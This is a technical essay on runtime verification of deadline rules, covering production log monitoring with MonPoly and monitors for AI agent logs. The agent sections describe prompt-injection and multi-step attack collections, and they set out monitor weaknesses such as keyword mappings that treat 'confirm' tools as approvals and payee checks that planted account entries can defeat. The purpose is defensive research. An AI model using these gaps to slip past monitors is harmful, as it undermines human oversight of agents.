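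Some systems can respond without a person. A *proactive enforcer* is a program that reads events as a monitor does and can also order the system to act before a deadline passes. Hublet, Lima and colleagues built one called WhyEnf, described in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, and tried it on rules from European data protection law. In one of their examples, a user asks a company on day 10 to delete some data, and the company has 30 days to do it. The enforcer records this obligation and reduces the remaining time each day. On day 40 no time remains, so it orders the deletion.

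The enforcer waits until the last day because a good enforcer is *transparent*, which means that it doesn't intervene if the system follows the rule by itself. On day 39, the company might still delete the data unprompted. The method requires a deadline because the enforcer could otherwise postpone the deletion forever.

Acting at the last moment also requires speed. Hublet and colleagues give the condition

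t > δ_S + 2δ_SE + δ_E,

where t is the time between two ticks of the clock, δ_S the longest time the system needs to report events and carry out commands, δ_SE the longest time a message takes between system and enforcer, and δ_E the longest time the enforcer needs to decide. With a tick of one second, a system that needs 0.3 seconds, messages that take 0.1 seconds each way and an enforcer that needs 0.2 seconds add up to 0.7 seconds, which is fast enough. A successor called EnfGuard, which Hublet, Lima and colleagues present in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, can also enforce rules with sums and counts, and handles up to between 1,000 and 10,000 events a second, depending on the rules.

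An enforcer can handle a rule of the form "if A, then B" only if it can cause B or suppress A. It can handle the two-minute rule for geofencing messages because the response is an instruction that software can send to the cars. A two-minute delay could be dangerous near a fire, so an engineer should give the enforcer a stricter formula with a bound of a few seconds. For Article 73, an enforcer could send an incomplete first report on the fifteenth day, which would meet the outer limit but possibly not the main duty to report immediately.

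The 30-second rule for emergency calls requires a person to answer, and a program cannot make that happen. An enforcer could still suppress the trigger by rejecting calls whenever all the staff are busy. The formula would then be true every night, even if dispatchers could not get through at all.

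## What happened when monitors read production logs

Two studies ran MonPoly on logs from large systems in daily use. One checked the Internet Computer, a platform that runs applications on more than 1,200 machines, and the other checked over 35,000 computers with access to sensitive resources at Google. Neither was an AI system. The monitor's speed depended on the size of the logs and the form of the rules, and most of the other difficulties came from how engineers write logs. These findings should therefore apply to AI systems with similar logs, but the particular time limits and bugs are specific to the systems studied.

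### Eight policies for the Internet Computer

The Internet Computer runs applications that often handle money and have no single owner. Its machines, called *nodes*, form groups of 13 to 40 called *subnets*. All nodes in a subnet run the same applications and agree on the order of incoming requests by adding blocks of requests to a shared chain. A block's position in the chain is its *height*, and a block is *final* once the subnet has added it irreversibly. The nodes together write about 1,500 log entries a second, more than 400 gigabytes a day.

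Researchers at ETH Zurich and engineers at Dfinity, a developer of the Internet Computer, wrote eight policies in MFOTL. They looked for rules that the existing safeguards could not check well, according to *Monitoring the Internet Computer* (Basin, Dietiker and colleagues, 2023). System tests examine only the final output, and the platform's metrics are periodic summaries that omit the exact order of events.

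| Policy | Requirement | Result on production logs |
|---|---|---|
| clean-logs | No entry has the level "error" or "critical" | Kept up |
| reboot-count | A data centre has at most two unplanned reboots in 30 minutes | Kept up |
| logging-behavior | Each node writes about as many entries as the others in its subnet | Fell behind |
| unauthorized-connections | No node rejects a connection, unless the two nodes shared a subnet in the last 15 minutes | Fell behind |
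| finalized-height | The next block is final within 80 seconds | Entries not available |
| block-validation-latency | More than two thirds of a subnet's nodes validate a proposed block within a set time | Entries not available |
| finalization-consistency | Two nodes in a subnet never finalise different blocks at the same height | Entries not available |
| replica-divergence | A node whose data differ from the rest of its subnet eventually recovers | Entries not available |

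### The next block within 80 seconds

The finalized-height policy is a bounded response property. Let final(s,h) stand for the moment when the first node in subnet s finalises the block at height h. Without its exceptions, the policy is

□∀s.∀h.(final(s,h) → ◇[0,80s] final(s,h+1)).

Each block is the response to the one before it and the trigger for the next.

A new block normally takes about one second, but the protocol sets no firm limit because the time depends on network conditions and on how many nodes have failed. Long waits are improbable but possible. A bound of two seconds would cause false alarms whenever the network was slow, so Basin and colleagues chose 80 seconds, which a subnet would almost certainly exceed only because of a software bug or too many faulty nodes. The exact figure is a judgement, and its drawback is that a subnet that took a minute over every block, about sixty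 times longer than usual, would still satisfy the policy.

The formula that MonPoly evaluated looks for violations in the past. Simplified in the same way, it is

final(s,h+1) ∧ ◆(80s,∞) final(s,h).

This is the late-answer formula from the emergency line, and it has the same weakness. Suppose a subnet finalises block 500 at 10:00:00 and block 501 at 10:02:00. The deadline passes at 10:01:20, and MonPoly reports the breach 40 seconds later, when block 501 appears. If the subnet stops for good after block 500, the formula never becomes true and MonPoly reports nothing. Detecting a permanent stall would require the absent-answer formula as well.

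Dfinity would probably learn of a permanent stall anyway, because the platform's metrics can trigger an alert when block production drops too low. But someone who had only the log and the policy's verdict could mistake a stalled subnet for a working one.

The full formula also ignores delays while a subnet's membership is changing, since a new node needs time to catch up. It compares two blocks only if the first nodes to finalise them were running the same software version, so a stall that engineers ended by installing new software would probably go unreported.

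The replica-divergence policy has no time limit, so no monitor could detect a breach while the platform was running. Tests do end, so the researchers' software adds an artificial event at the end of each test log, and the formula flags every node that has diverged and not recovered by then. This makes the policy checkable in tests, but a node that diverges just before the end counts as a violation even if it would have recovered a second later.

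### Test logs and three hours of production

The researchers first monitored 67 logs from successful system tests. Half of these logs had at most 8,059 raw entries, and the longest had 860,164. For a typical log, MonPoly and the software that prepared its input needed three to five milliseconds per event, depending on the policy. These timings exclude five of the 536 combinations of policy and log, which exceeded a 30-minute limit.

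Basin and colleagues report that monitoring lengthened the tests by less than 23%. They got this figure by dividing the longest monitoring time, 80 minutes, by the duration of the longest test, 362 minutes, so monitoring could have lengthened a shorter test by a larger percentage.

The production log covered three hours and contained 16.9 million raw entries, about 60 gigabytes of text. The event mapping reduced them to 1.55 million events, or 144 a second. MonPoly could not check four of the eight policies on this log because they rely on *debug-level* entries, the detailed messages that programmers use to find faults. Dfinity omits these in production to reduce the load on its logging system. The four include both policies about response times, finalized-height and block-validation-latency, so the study shows that MonPoly can check such deadlines in tests but has no production results for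 them.

The researchers replayed the production log at its original speed to see whether MonPoly could check the other four policies online, and measured how far it fell behind. With clean-logs and reboot-count, the delay rose in bursts and then shrank again, so MonPoly could have kept up indefinitely. With logging-behavior, the delay began to rise steeply after about 13 minutes, and the researchers stopped the run when it reached ten minutes. With unauthorized-connections, the delay reached that limit immediately. Offline, neither logging-behavior nor unauthorized-connections finished within four hours.

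Even clean-logs, which only checks for entries marked as errors from active nodes, took about 1.7 hours to process three hours of logs. That is fast enough to keep up, but it leaves little spare capacity for a busier platform.

The number of events cannot be the whole explanation. *Scalable Online First-Order Monitoring*, by Schneider, Basin and colleagues, reports that existing monitors for this kind of rule can process a few thousand events a second, far more than the 144 here. The two slow policies make MonPoly repeat calculations about the nodes at every time point, and production had ten times as many nodes as the tests. The researchers tried dividing the work among parallel monitors using Schneider and colleagues' method, which helped, but not enough. They suspect that each parallel monitor still had to process too many time points.

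A simple response deadline needs much less calculation. On a typical test log, finalized-height took 3.9 milliseconds per event, the same as clean-logs took in production. Finalized-height might well have kept up if the entries had existed, although debug-level logging would also have increased the number of events.

Newer monitors can be much faster on suitable rules. *Reelay* (2026) reports benchmarks in which the Reelay tool took 1 to 15 microseconds per message, while DejaVu took 4 to 37 on the tests it finished. Those benchmarks use different logs and simpler rules that refer only to the past, so the times are not directly comparable with MonPoly's.

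### How Google's log was cut into slices

The Google study worked offline, on two years of logs. Basin, Caronni and colleagues, in *Scalable Offline Monitoring* (2014), checked six security policies, three of which set a deadline for a response:

- A remote login session must end within 24 hours.
- A computer that downloads a new configuration must install it within 30 minutes.
- A computer that is on the company network, and has gone three days without an update, must contact the update server within 20 minutes.

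The computers uploaded about a terabyte of logs a day. The researchers extracted 26 billion relevant events, which took up 0.4 terabytes. About 91% were heartbeats showing that a computer was switched on or connected to the company network. The monitor used these to determine when a rule didn't apply. For example, the 30-minute deadline applies only if the computer is still running some minutes after the download, since its user may have switched it off.

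The log contains 1.114 billion logins and 1.048 billion logouts, so at least 66 million sessions have no recorded end. The policy does not require a logout if the computer left the company network, on the assumption that the connection then closed. It is unclear whether such departures account for all the missing logouts.

One computer would have needed about three weeks to check a single policy, so the researchers divided the log into 10,000 *slices* and spread these over 1,000 computers. Every event in the log names the computer it concerns, and a formula turned that name into a slice number from 0 to 9,999. All events for one computer therefore went to the same slice, and no event had to be copied. Cutting the log at arbitrary places would have separated logins from their logouts and caused false alarms.

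Other rules do require copying. In one of the researchers' examples, a login to computer c in session s must lead within five time units to a notification that names the session but not the computer:

login(c,s) → ◇[0,5] notify(server,s).

Dividing four logins and four notifications into two slices by computer produces twelve entries instead of eight. Each slice receives two logins but needs all four notifications, because no notification shows which computer it belongs to. Dividing by session copies nothing, because each slice receives two logins and only the two matching notifications.

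Harvan, Basin and colleagues (2013), in *Checking System Compliance by Slicing and Monitoring Logs*, prove that slicing loses no violations. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each slice is responsible for certain data values and a certain period, and together the slices cover every value and every moment.
2. For the values and times it is responsible for, a slice contains every event that can affect the verdict, so the verdict is the same as on the whole log.
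3. Any violation in the whole log concerns particular values at a particular time. Some slice is responsible for them, and the monitor finds the violation there.

With certain formulas, a monitor may also report false violations for values not assigned to its slice, and a program then has to discard those reports. This problem does not occur with the six Google policies.

A log can also be sliced by time, but neighbouring slices must overlap by as much as the rule looks ahead or back. For the 24-hour limit on sessions, a one-day slice must also include the next day, so the monitor reads every entry twice. With one-week slices, it reads only one seventh of the entries twice. For the 30-second rule, the overlap would be negligible. For a 15-day reporting deadline, one-day slices would make the monitor read each entry 16 times, so slices of several months would be more sensible.

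| Policy | Total time on 1,000 computers | Longest time for one slice | Sum over all slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session limit of 24 hours | 11 h 56 min | 10 h 40 min | 22.7 days |
| The other five | 2 h 4 min to 2 h 32 min | 46 to 66 min | 21.1 to 21.4 days |

The session policy required little more total work than the others, but it took about five times as long to finish because a few slices were very large. The median slice was 61 megabytes, while the largest was 1.8 gigabytes and took one computer more than ten hours to process. As a result, a thousand computers finished the session policy only about 46 times faster than one would have.

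The researchers suggest dividing such slices further, by session or by time. They also mention stopping the monitor after a time limit and ignoring the slice. The verdicts on all other slices would remain valid, but this is a poor choice for an audit, since a computer with an unusually large log may be the one that most needs checking.

Google's logs were too sensitive for the researchers to publish the violations, so the study gives no figure for how often they occurred. It does mention that some people used their computers on a Monday to access sensitive resources before installing the updates they had missed over the weekend. The monitoring also helped establish when the update process had failed on certain types of computer.

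### Getting usable events from the logs

The Internet Computer team began with rules in ordinary language and then looked for the events that each rule needed. In most cases the logs did not contain enough information. Engineers extended the log messages where they could, but sometimes they concluded that logging an event was not feasible, and the team gave up the rule. The eight published policies are therefore the ones for which the team could obtain evidence, at least in tests. An outside auditor would probably have had to abandon more rules, because auditors cannot ask for new log messages.

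Basin and colleagues found it harder to make a rule precise than to translate a precise rule into logic. Even experts overlooked unusual cases and recent changes to the system. When a draft policy reported violations on sample logs, the team had to work out whether the cause was a bug in the platform, an imprecise rule or a mistake in the formula. They found more kinds of real bugs while drafting policies than while monitoring logs against the finished ones. The paper gives no counts, and monitoring may have found fewer kinds partly because engineers had already fixed the bugs found during drafting. Still, the result suggests that a company would benefit somewhat from writing such policies even if it seldom ran the monitor afterwards.

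Nodes that logged nothing caused a subtler problem. The logging-behavior policy counts each node's entries over ten minutes and compares the count with what is typical for its subnet. But MFOTL's per-node count gives no result for a node with no entries, so a node that had stopped logging would drop out of the comparison, although it is the node most in need of attention. The formula therefore adds a count of zero for every active node before computing the totals.

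This works only with a reliable list of active nodes. The team took the list from the platform's central registry because a faulty node's information might be wrong. The registry also supplied the platform's state at the start of each log, because a log does not record nodes joining before it began.

Changes to the logging code also broke the event mapping, which recognised entries by their wording. Engineers usually assume that people will read their log messages, so they reword them freely. The team added tests that check whether the mapping still recognises the messages it needs. They also recommend logging in a fixed format, which lets software detect a mismatch before the program runs.

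A change in what a log entry means is harder to notice. If a programmer moved the emergency line's "call answered" log statement to the point where the line opens, the mapping would still work, but the monitor would count recorded greetings as answers. Basin and colleagues describe detecting such changes as an open problem.

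## What the logs of AI agents record

An AI agent's log usually has four kinds of entry: messages from the user, messages from the model, *tool calls*, in which the model asks a program to do something, and *tool results*, which the program returns. Suppose the driverless-car operator used an agent to clear cars out of the way of fire engines. The log of one request might look like this:

| Step | Kind of entry | Content |
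|---|---|---|
| 1 | User message | A dispatcher writes that car 12 is blocking a fire engine |
| 2 | Tool call | find_vehicle(12) |
| 3 | Tool result | The car's position |
| 4 | Tool call | move_vehicle(12) |
| 5 | Tool result | "Command accepted" |
| 6 | Model message | The agent tells the dispatcher that the car is moving |

Somebody has to decide which entry counts as the response. Step 4 is only an attempt, and step 6 is only the model's statement. Step 5 is better evidence, though it shows only that the car received a command, not that it moved. Even then, nobody could check a deadline, because the table has step numbers but no times. The largest public collections of agent attacks also lack times.

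### Replaying recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested how much a monitor can find in such logs. The researchers took recorded runs from three collections:

- AgentDojo tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The main analysis used runs of OpenAI's GPT-4o model, 6,680 with an attack and 123 without. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of them.
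- STAC has 483 attacks that spread the harm over a chain of tool calls, each of which looks innocent by itself.
- R-Judge has 571 agent records that people have labelled, 301 as unsafe and 270 as safe.

The event mapping sorted tool calls into five classes of risky action by looking for keywords in the tools' names: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and operating devices or changing settings. Each class had one rule, which required an approval at some earlier point. For deletions it was

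□∀a.(destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)).

This is a precedence rule without a time limit. In one STAC chain, the agent called search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. The mapping dropped the first two calls, turned the third into an approval and the fourth into a destructive action, and the rule held. A weakness of the mapping is that it counts a call to a tool with "confirm" in its name as an approval, even if no person confirmed anything.

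| Collection | Runs | Share that broke at least one rule |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Successful attacks | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo | Runs without an attack | 29.3% |
| STAC | Attack chains | 71.8% |
| R-Judge | Unsafe records | 23.6% |
| R-Judge | Safe records | 16.3% |

The researchers ran MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu on the same STAC events as their own program. All three flagged the same 347 chains as that program, which makes a programming error in the monitors unlikely. This agreement does not test the mapping, because all four programs read the mapping's output.

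The detection rates are less impressive than they look because AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals. The condition "approved earlier" was therefore never true, and every risky action broke a rule. A list of forbidden words would have given the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where moving money is the agent's job, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs. The researchers recommend the generic rules for choosing which runs a person should review, not for blocking actions.

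A rule that uses more of the log did better by flagging a bank transfer only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. It raised false alarms in 24% of ordinary banking runs, compared with 44% for the generic rule on money, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. That comparison included only 25 ordinary runs, but in 700 runs from many models the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. However, an attacker can defeat it by planting a fake account entry.

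The study also found that in 52.4% of successful AgentDojo attacks, at least one rule fired before the last harmful call, typically one tool call earlier. The logs do not record how long a call takes, so they cannot be used to determine whether one call gives a person enough time to step in.

### Timed rules without timed data

The researchers checked what each collection records:

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
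|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | none | none | none |
| State of the system | none | none | none |

Without timestamps, the log of the three emergency calls would be call(c1), call(c2), answer(c1), answer(c2), call(c3). The sequence would be the same if staff had answered c2 after 25 seconds instead of 42. No monitor could distinguish the late answer from a timely one, so nobody can test a timed property on these collections.

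The researchers therefore wrote their own logs for three timed rules and ran MonPoly on them:

| Rule | Passed | Violated |
|---|---|---|
| An export of data needs consent from the last 24 hours | Consent 12 hours earlier | Consent 48 hours earlier |
| A device may operate at most twice in 6 hours | Operations at hours 30, 33 and 40 | Operations at hours 0, 2 and 5 |
| A command needs authorisation from the last 8 hours | Authorisation 6 hours earlier | Authorisation 40 hours earlier |

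In another invented log, set in a smart building, MonPoly found all six violations and raised no alarm on the seven permitted actions. One violation involved only timing, because a compressor started four hours after somebody opened a damper and the rule allowed three. MonPoly also gave the right verdict on all 1,400 logs that the researchers generated with a program.

These perfect scores show that MonPoly applies its time operators correctly, but not how often agents break such rules, since the researchers wrote the logs to fit the rules. The formulas also differ slightly from their descriptions. For example, the text requires consent "less than 24 h old", but the formula accepts consent exactly 24 hours old.

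All the timed rules in the study concern what happened before an action, and none requires a response within a given time after a trigger. The study therefore contains no result for a rule like the 30-second one, even on invented data.

### Why the approvals are missing

A log may lack approvals because nobody recorded them or because there were none. The second explanation fits AgentDojo. Every run has exactly one user message, which sets the task, and the agent then works alone, so the user has no chance to approve a proposal.

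STAC averages 2.61 user messages per run, so its runs can include approvals. Searching the messages instead of the tool names turned up words of permission in 39 of 483 chains, or 70 with a looser search. An approval could have prevented something only if it came before the harmful step, and this happened in just three chains.

The comparison set was 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents for shops and airlines. Its instructions require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing a booking or an order. The runs average 7.08 user messages, and 52.5% of the runs contain explicit permission before the change. A search of tool names alone would have missed this permission, since τ-bench has no approval tool either.

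The lack of approvals is therefore specific to the attack collections and not a general feature of agent logs. τ-bench has no attack labels, so the researchers could not use it to measure detection. They suggest combining its conversational style with AgentDojo's attacks.

### Twelve fields for each event

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* proposes that every event in an agent log should have twelve fields:

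| Fields | Purpose |
|---|---|
| timestamp, session_id | When the event happened, and in which session |
| actor, tool, action | Who did what, and with which tool |
| object, recipient | What the action affected, and who received something |
| source, trust_domain | Where information came from, and how far to trust it |
| approval_id | Which approval covers the action |
| state_before, state_after | How the action changed the system |

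The three collections record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and recipient. The researchers argue that recording the remaining fields would take little effort because the software around the agent has them all when the agent calls a tool. That can't be quite true of state_after, which exists only once the tool has finished, but the general point is plausible.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool call in a similar way, but where the schema has a single actor, it includes the whole chain of people and programs that passed authority on, from the user to the agent to any helper agents. A log needs something of this kind for a deadline that moves from one organisation to another, such as the deployer's duty to report if the provider stays silent.

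The twelve fields would be enough to check the timed rules in the study but not a response deadline, because an identifier connects an approval to its action but no field connects a response to its incident. In the example of the blocked fire engine, the object of the dispatcher's message might be a street address, and the object of the command might be car 12. An engineer would have to add an incident number to both events. The schema also has only one timestamp per event, so a ten-minute tool call needs separate events for its start and end.

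### When the mapping mislabels a tool

To measure the errors of their keyword mapping, the researchers sorted 54 tool names by hand and compared the results. The mapping found 27 of the 32 correct labels and added three wrong ones. Its *recall*, the share of correct labels that it found, was 27/32 = 0.84. Its *precision*, the share of its own labels that were correct, was 27/30 = 0.90.

Single mistakes had large effects. An early version of the mapping treated any tool name containing "ack" as an acknowledgement, and hence as an approval. "Slack" contains those letters, so each of 595 calls to tools such as invite_user_to_slack kept every later rule in its run from firing. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection in the tasks using the Slack messaging service from 40.3% to 63.9%. Another keyword, "transaction", made the mapping treat looking up old payments as moving money.

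The final results still depend on the mapping. Across four versions of it, the detection rate on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and the false alarm rate from 26.0% to 43.9%. There are too many tools to fix this realistically by labelling each one by hand. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools.

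For a response deadline, the effect of an error depends on which event the mapping gets wrong:

| Error | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| Misses a trigger | No clock starts, and a late response goes unnoticed |
| Adds a false trigger | Nobody responds to it, and the monitor reports a false breach |
| Misses a response | A timely response looks absent |
| Adds a false response | A late or absent response looks timely |

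Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents in a year and responds late to 50. Its incident detector has a recall of 0.84, the same as the tool mapping, and recognises every response correctly. If the detector is equally likely to miss incidents with late and on-time responses, it finds on average 840 incidents, of which 0.84 × 50 = 42 have late responses. It misses the other eight late responses, but the measured rate of lateness is still 5% (42 of 840), the same as the true rate (50 of 1,000).

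The assumption about lateness is doubtful, though, because an incident described in an unusual way may be hard to recognise, both for the staff who should respond and for the detector. If the detector still finds 840 incidents but only 30 of the 50 late ones, the company's rate appears to be 3.6%.

False triggers can do even more damage. With a precision of 0.90, the detector flags about 93 false incidents along with the 840 real ones. No response follows the false ones, so the monitor reports 93 false breaches alongside 42 real ones, and fewer than a third of its alarms are correct. Most alarms can therefore be false even when 90% of the flagged incidents are real, because few real incidents get a late response and nearly every false one is reported as a breach.

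### When a language model labels the events

Keyword matching works for tool names but poorly for free text. A dispatcher may write "your car is in our way again", which a list of keywords would probably not identify as an incident. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) use a language model to label the events in each message and a separate monitor to check the order of the labelled events against a formula.

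They compared this with asking a language model for a verdict on the whole log. Models judging alone became less accurate as the events got further apart and as the number of rules or kinds of event grew. When the work was divided, even small models matched or outperformed the strongest models judging alone. Distance matters for deadlines because thousands of unrelated entries may separate an incident from its response, but a table of open calls handles such gaps easily.

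The labels still depend on the model that assigns them, so two auditors with the same log and the same formula may get different verdicts if they use different models or different versions of one model. The company should store each label with the message, the model version and the instructions given to the model. An auditor can then repeat the timing check exactly and examine any disputed labels separately.

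Hindsight is another difficulty. A model that reads the whole log may recognise an early complaint as an incident only because a later message mentions an injury. If the monitor starts the clock at the complaint, it may find the company late by a standard that nobody could have applied at the time. *SpecGuard* (2026), a system that detects attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, avoids part of this problem because its labels for a user's message do not depend on the reply that follows. An incident detector could similarly use only what the log contained when the message arrived. The clock should also start at the message's own timestamp, not when the model labels it.

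The choice of rules matters as well as the labels. On the same 571 R-Judge records, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) found 87.0% of the unsafe records, compared with 23.6% for the five generic rules. Of the records it flagged, 97.0% were unsafe. It used no language model during checking. Its rules came from R-Judge's own list of risks, so it would probably do less well on logs from elsewhere. Most of what it missed was harm in the meaning of a text.

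### Order or elapsed time

Several recent systems check running agents against temporal rules. Dantas and colleagues surveyed many of these systems and report that the dominant notation is linear temporal logic, which counts steps rather than seconds. The table compares five systems on the two points that matter for a deadline.

| System | What it counts | Does it measure elapsed time? | What happens if a response never comes |
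|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLTL | Tool calls | No | It reports the violation after the run |
| Agent-C | Tool calls | No | It objects when the agent tries to finish |
| TemporalGuard | The conversation so far | Its published summary mentions only order | Its rules look backwards |
| ContrAgent | The agent's actions | Through an optional test outside its formal model | It reports the violation at the end of the session |
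| AgenticRV | Steps of the monitor, in the published tests | It records timestamps, but the tests did not use them | The tested rules look backwards |

In AgentLTL (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), each log entry consists of a tool's name, its arguments, its result and a step number. A typical rule requires the agent to eventually cite a source after every search. While the agent is working, the system blocks calls that certainly break a rule, but it can check "eventually" rules only after the run ends. Blocking a call with a warning improved compliance for five of seven models.

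*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system with rules called Before, After and Seq. The After rule can require, for instance, that an agent closes every file it opens. On τ-bench tasks, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The paper describes events as happening "at time t", but t is an event's position in the log, so an agent that closed a file a week after opening it would still comply fully.

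*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes TemporalGuard as a past-time temporal logic that enforces constraints on a conversation up to the present moment. This logic suits rules such as "verify the customer before discussing the account". To catch a missing response, TemporalGuard would need something like the absent-answer formula from the emergency line, with a time limit in it.

ContrAgent, the system that Xiao and colleagues built, comes closest to handling a deadline. Its ordinary response rule has no time limit, so the obligation stays open until the session ends. A stricter version requires the response to be the agent's very next action, but the agent might take an hour over that action. The system also has a test called Since, which measures the clock time since an earlier event. As with the past-tense formulas for the emergency line, an engineer would need two rules: every call gets an answer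 before the session ends, and whenever the agent answers, at most 30 seconds have passed since the call. These rules would not detect an unanswered call until the end of the session, which could be months later for a long-running agent.

AgenticRV is Ferrando's system for blocking forbidden operations. In his experiments, an agent could repair a fault only if it had received approval within the last six monitor steps and saved a checkpoint within the last three. Six steps may take two seconds or two days, and Ferrando says that a limit in physical time would require timestamp-based monitoring.

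Counting steps also makes the result depend on which entries are logged. If an engineer removes routine diagnostic entries to save space, fewer steps separate the approval from the repair, so an approval that was too old can pass. Removing those entries would not affect the 30-second rule if the log has timestamps.

Ferrando also tested his monitors on events without the identifier of the incident they belong to. The monitors blocked all six unsafe requests to send a report when the identifiers were present, but allowed one when they were missing, because the approval for one incident also counted for another. This is another form of the matching problem from the emergency line.

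One earlier system does measure elapsed time. Maris, the privacy system with the 3,600-second rule, runs MonPoly inside the agents' software. According to the replay study, Maris's developers tested it on three of their own applications, with 20 artificial queries each. Tools for timed rules exist, but there is little evidence of how they perform on real agents.

### Timestamps and identifiers in current standards

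Companies that run agents often have better logs than the research collections. Many use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the *span*, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time, its own identifier and one for the larger task. If an agent's software writes a span for each tool call, a monitor can read how long the call took directly from the span.

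OpenTelemetry has specific conventions for AI systems. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a span represents one call to a model, and the span's name should contain the operation and the model. Other conventions cover agents and their tools. Honeycomb, which sells software for analysing such records, says that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can already produce them, with the tool's name and a conversation identifier. The missing timestamps in AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge therefore seem to be a defect of those collections, much like the missing approvals.

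A conversation identifier solves only part of the matching problem, because two incidents that a dispatcher reports in one conversation would share it.

The time when a user's message arrived can also be hard to recover. Earlier versions of the conventions had a separate event for each message. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that the conventions' developers dropped this design because long conversations produced large numbers of small events that were hard to search. If the software instead stores the messages with the model call, the log may include the time the model started work but not the time the message arrived. A message that waited ten minutes in a queue would then appear to have been answered immediately. To check a response deadline, the company should record the message's arrival as a separate event.

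OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. Greptime lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, and in May 2026 the conventions still had the status "Development". Version 1.37 replaced the field gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name, so an event mapping that looks for the old name would find nothing in newer logs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says that existing software should not switch versions by default, but should let users choose the new one through a setting. This protects mappings that already work, but two agents in the same company may then use different names for the same thing, so the company should record the version with its logs.

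## Timestamps from clocks that disagree

A trigger and its response often get their timestamps from different machines. A telephone exchange might log emergency calls while each employee's workstation logs the answers. An AI agent's log may combine entries from the company's server, a car and another firm's tool. *Clock skew* is the difference between two machines' clocks at the same moment, and it distorts every delay a monitor measures between their timestamps.

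*Predicate Monitoring in Distributed Cyber-physical Systems* (2023) gives the example of two drones whose clocks read 5 and 5.2 at the same physical moment. A monitor that combines the drones' states using these readings may miss a violation or report one that never happened.

### Happened, recorded, received

An event happens at one time, a machine records it at another, and the monitor receives the entry later still. Suppose an employee picks up a call at 09:00:52.0. The workstation may record the time as 09:00:52.3, and the entry may reach the central log at 09:00:55. The 30-second rule applies to the actual pick-up time, which the log does not contain.

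The documentation of Rock, a software toolkit for robots, lists several causes of the gap between an event and its timestamp. A sensor takes time to measure, the data take time to reach the processor, and the operating system may run the driver late. Clocks on different computers may also disagree. The documentation divides the gap into *latency*, the constant part, and *jitter*, the part that varies. When the monitor subtracts the call's timestamp from the answer's, latency cancels out if it is the same for both, but jitter does not.

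A monitor could avoid skew by timing both entries' arrival on its own clock, but variation in transmission time would then cause errors. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) assumes that every entry takes between δ and δ + j to arrive (the paper writes ε for j). If the call entry takes δ and the answer entry takes δ + j, the measured wait is too long by j. In the opposite case, it is too short by j, and neither error depends on the size of δ.

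Arrival times are therefore good enough if j is small. But Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues point out that the delays between a system and its monitor are often large and variable. For the emergency line, the recorded timestamps are usually better, especially if some entries arrive late.

### The d ± ε rule

Suppose that the exchange's clock reads s when a call arrives, and the workstation's clock reads t when an employee answers. The measured delay is m = t − s. Let t′ be the reading of the exchange's clock at the moment of the answer. The actual delay is D = t′ − s, so

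m − D = t − t′.

If the two clocks never differ by more than ε, the right-hand side lies between −ε and ε, and the actual delay lies between m − ε and m + ε. For a bound d, it follows that

- if m ≤ d − ε, the answer was in time;
- if m > d + ε, the answer was late;
- for any m between these limits, the verdict is unknown.

With d = 30 seconds and ε = 0.5 seconds, a measured delay of up to 29.5 seconds proves compliance and one above 30.5 seconds proves a violation. Suppose the exchange records call(c5) at 09:10:00.0 and the workstation records answer(c5) at 09:10:29.6. The measured delay is 29.6 seconds, so the actual delay may be anything from 29.1 to 30.1 seconds. The verdict is therefore unknown, even though the measured delay is under 30 seconds. The verdicts on c1 and c2, with measured delays of 21 and 42 seconds, stay the same.

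The same margin applies when an answer is absent. The deadline for c3 was 09:02:00 on the exchange's clock, and the workstation's clock may have read up to 09:02:00.5 at that moment. A workstation heartbeat at 09:02:00.3 would not prove that c3 was late, because the deadline might not have passed yet, but one at 09:02:05 would, provided no earlier entry was missing.

The derivation assumes that the exchange's clock runs at the right speed during the wait. A small speed error hardly matters for a short deadline, since a clock that gains a second a day gains about 0.0003 seconds in 30 seconds. Over 15 days, the same clock would gain 15 seconds if uncorrected.

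The definition of ε also varies. *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (Henry, Jéron and colleagues, 2024) measures it from a hypothetical reference clock. Two clocks each within half a second of the reference can differ by a full second, so the limits become d ± 2ε, or 29 and 31 seconds. If a company says its clocks are accurate to half a second, an auditor has to find out which definition it uses.

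How much the unknown band matters depends on the deadline. For ε = 0.5 seconds between the two machines:

| Deadline | Proved in time | Proved late | Unknown band as a share of the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | up to 1.5 s | above 2.5 s | 50% |
| 5 seconds | up to 4.5 s | above 5.5 s | 20% |
| 30 seconds | up to 29.5 s | above 30.5 s | 3.3% |
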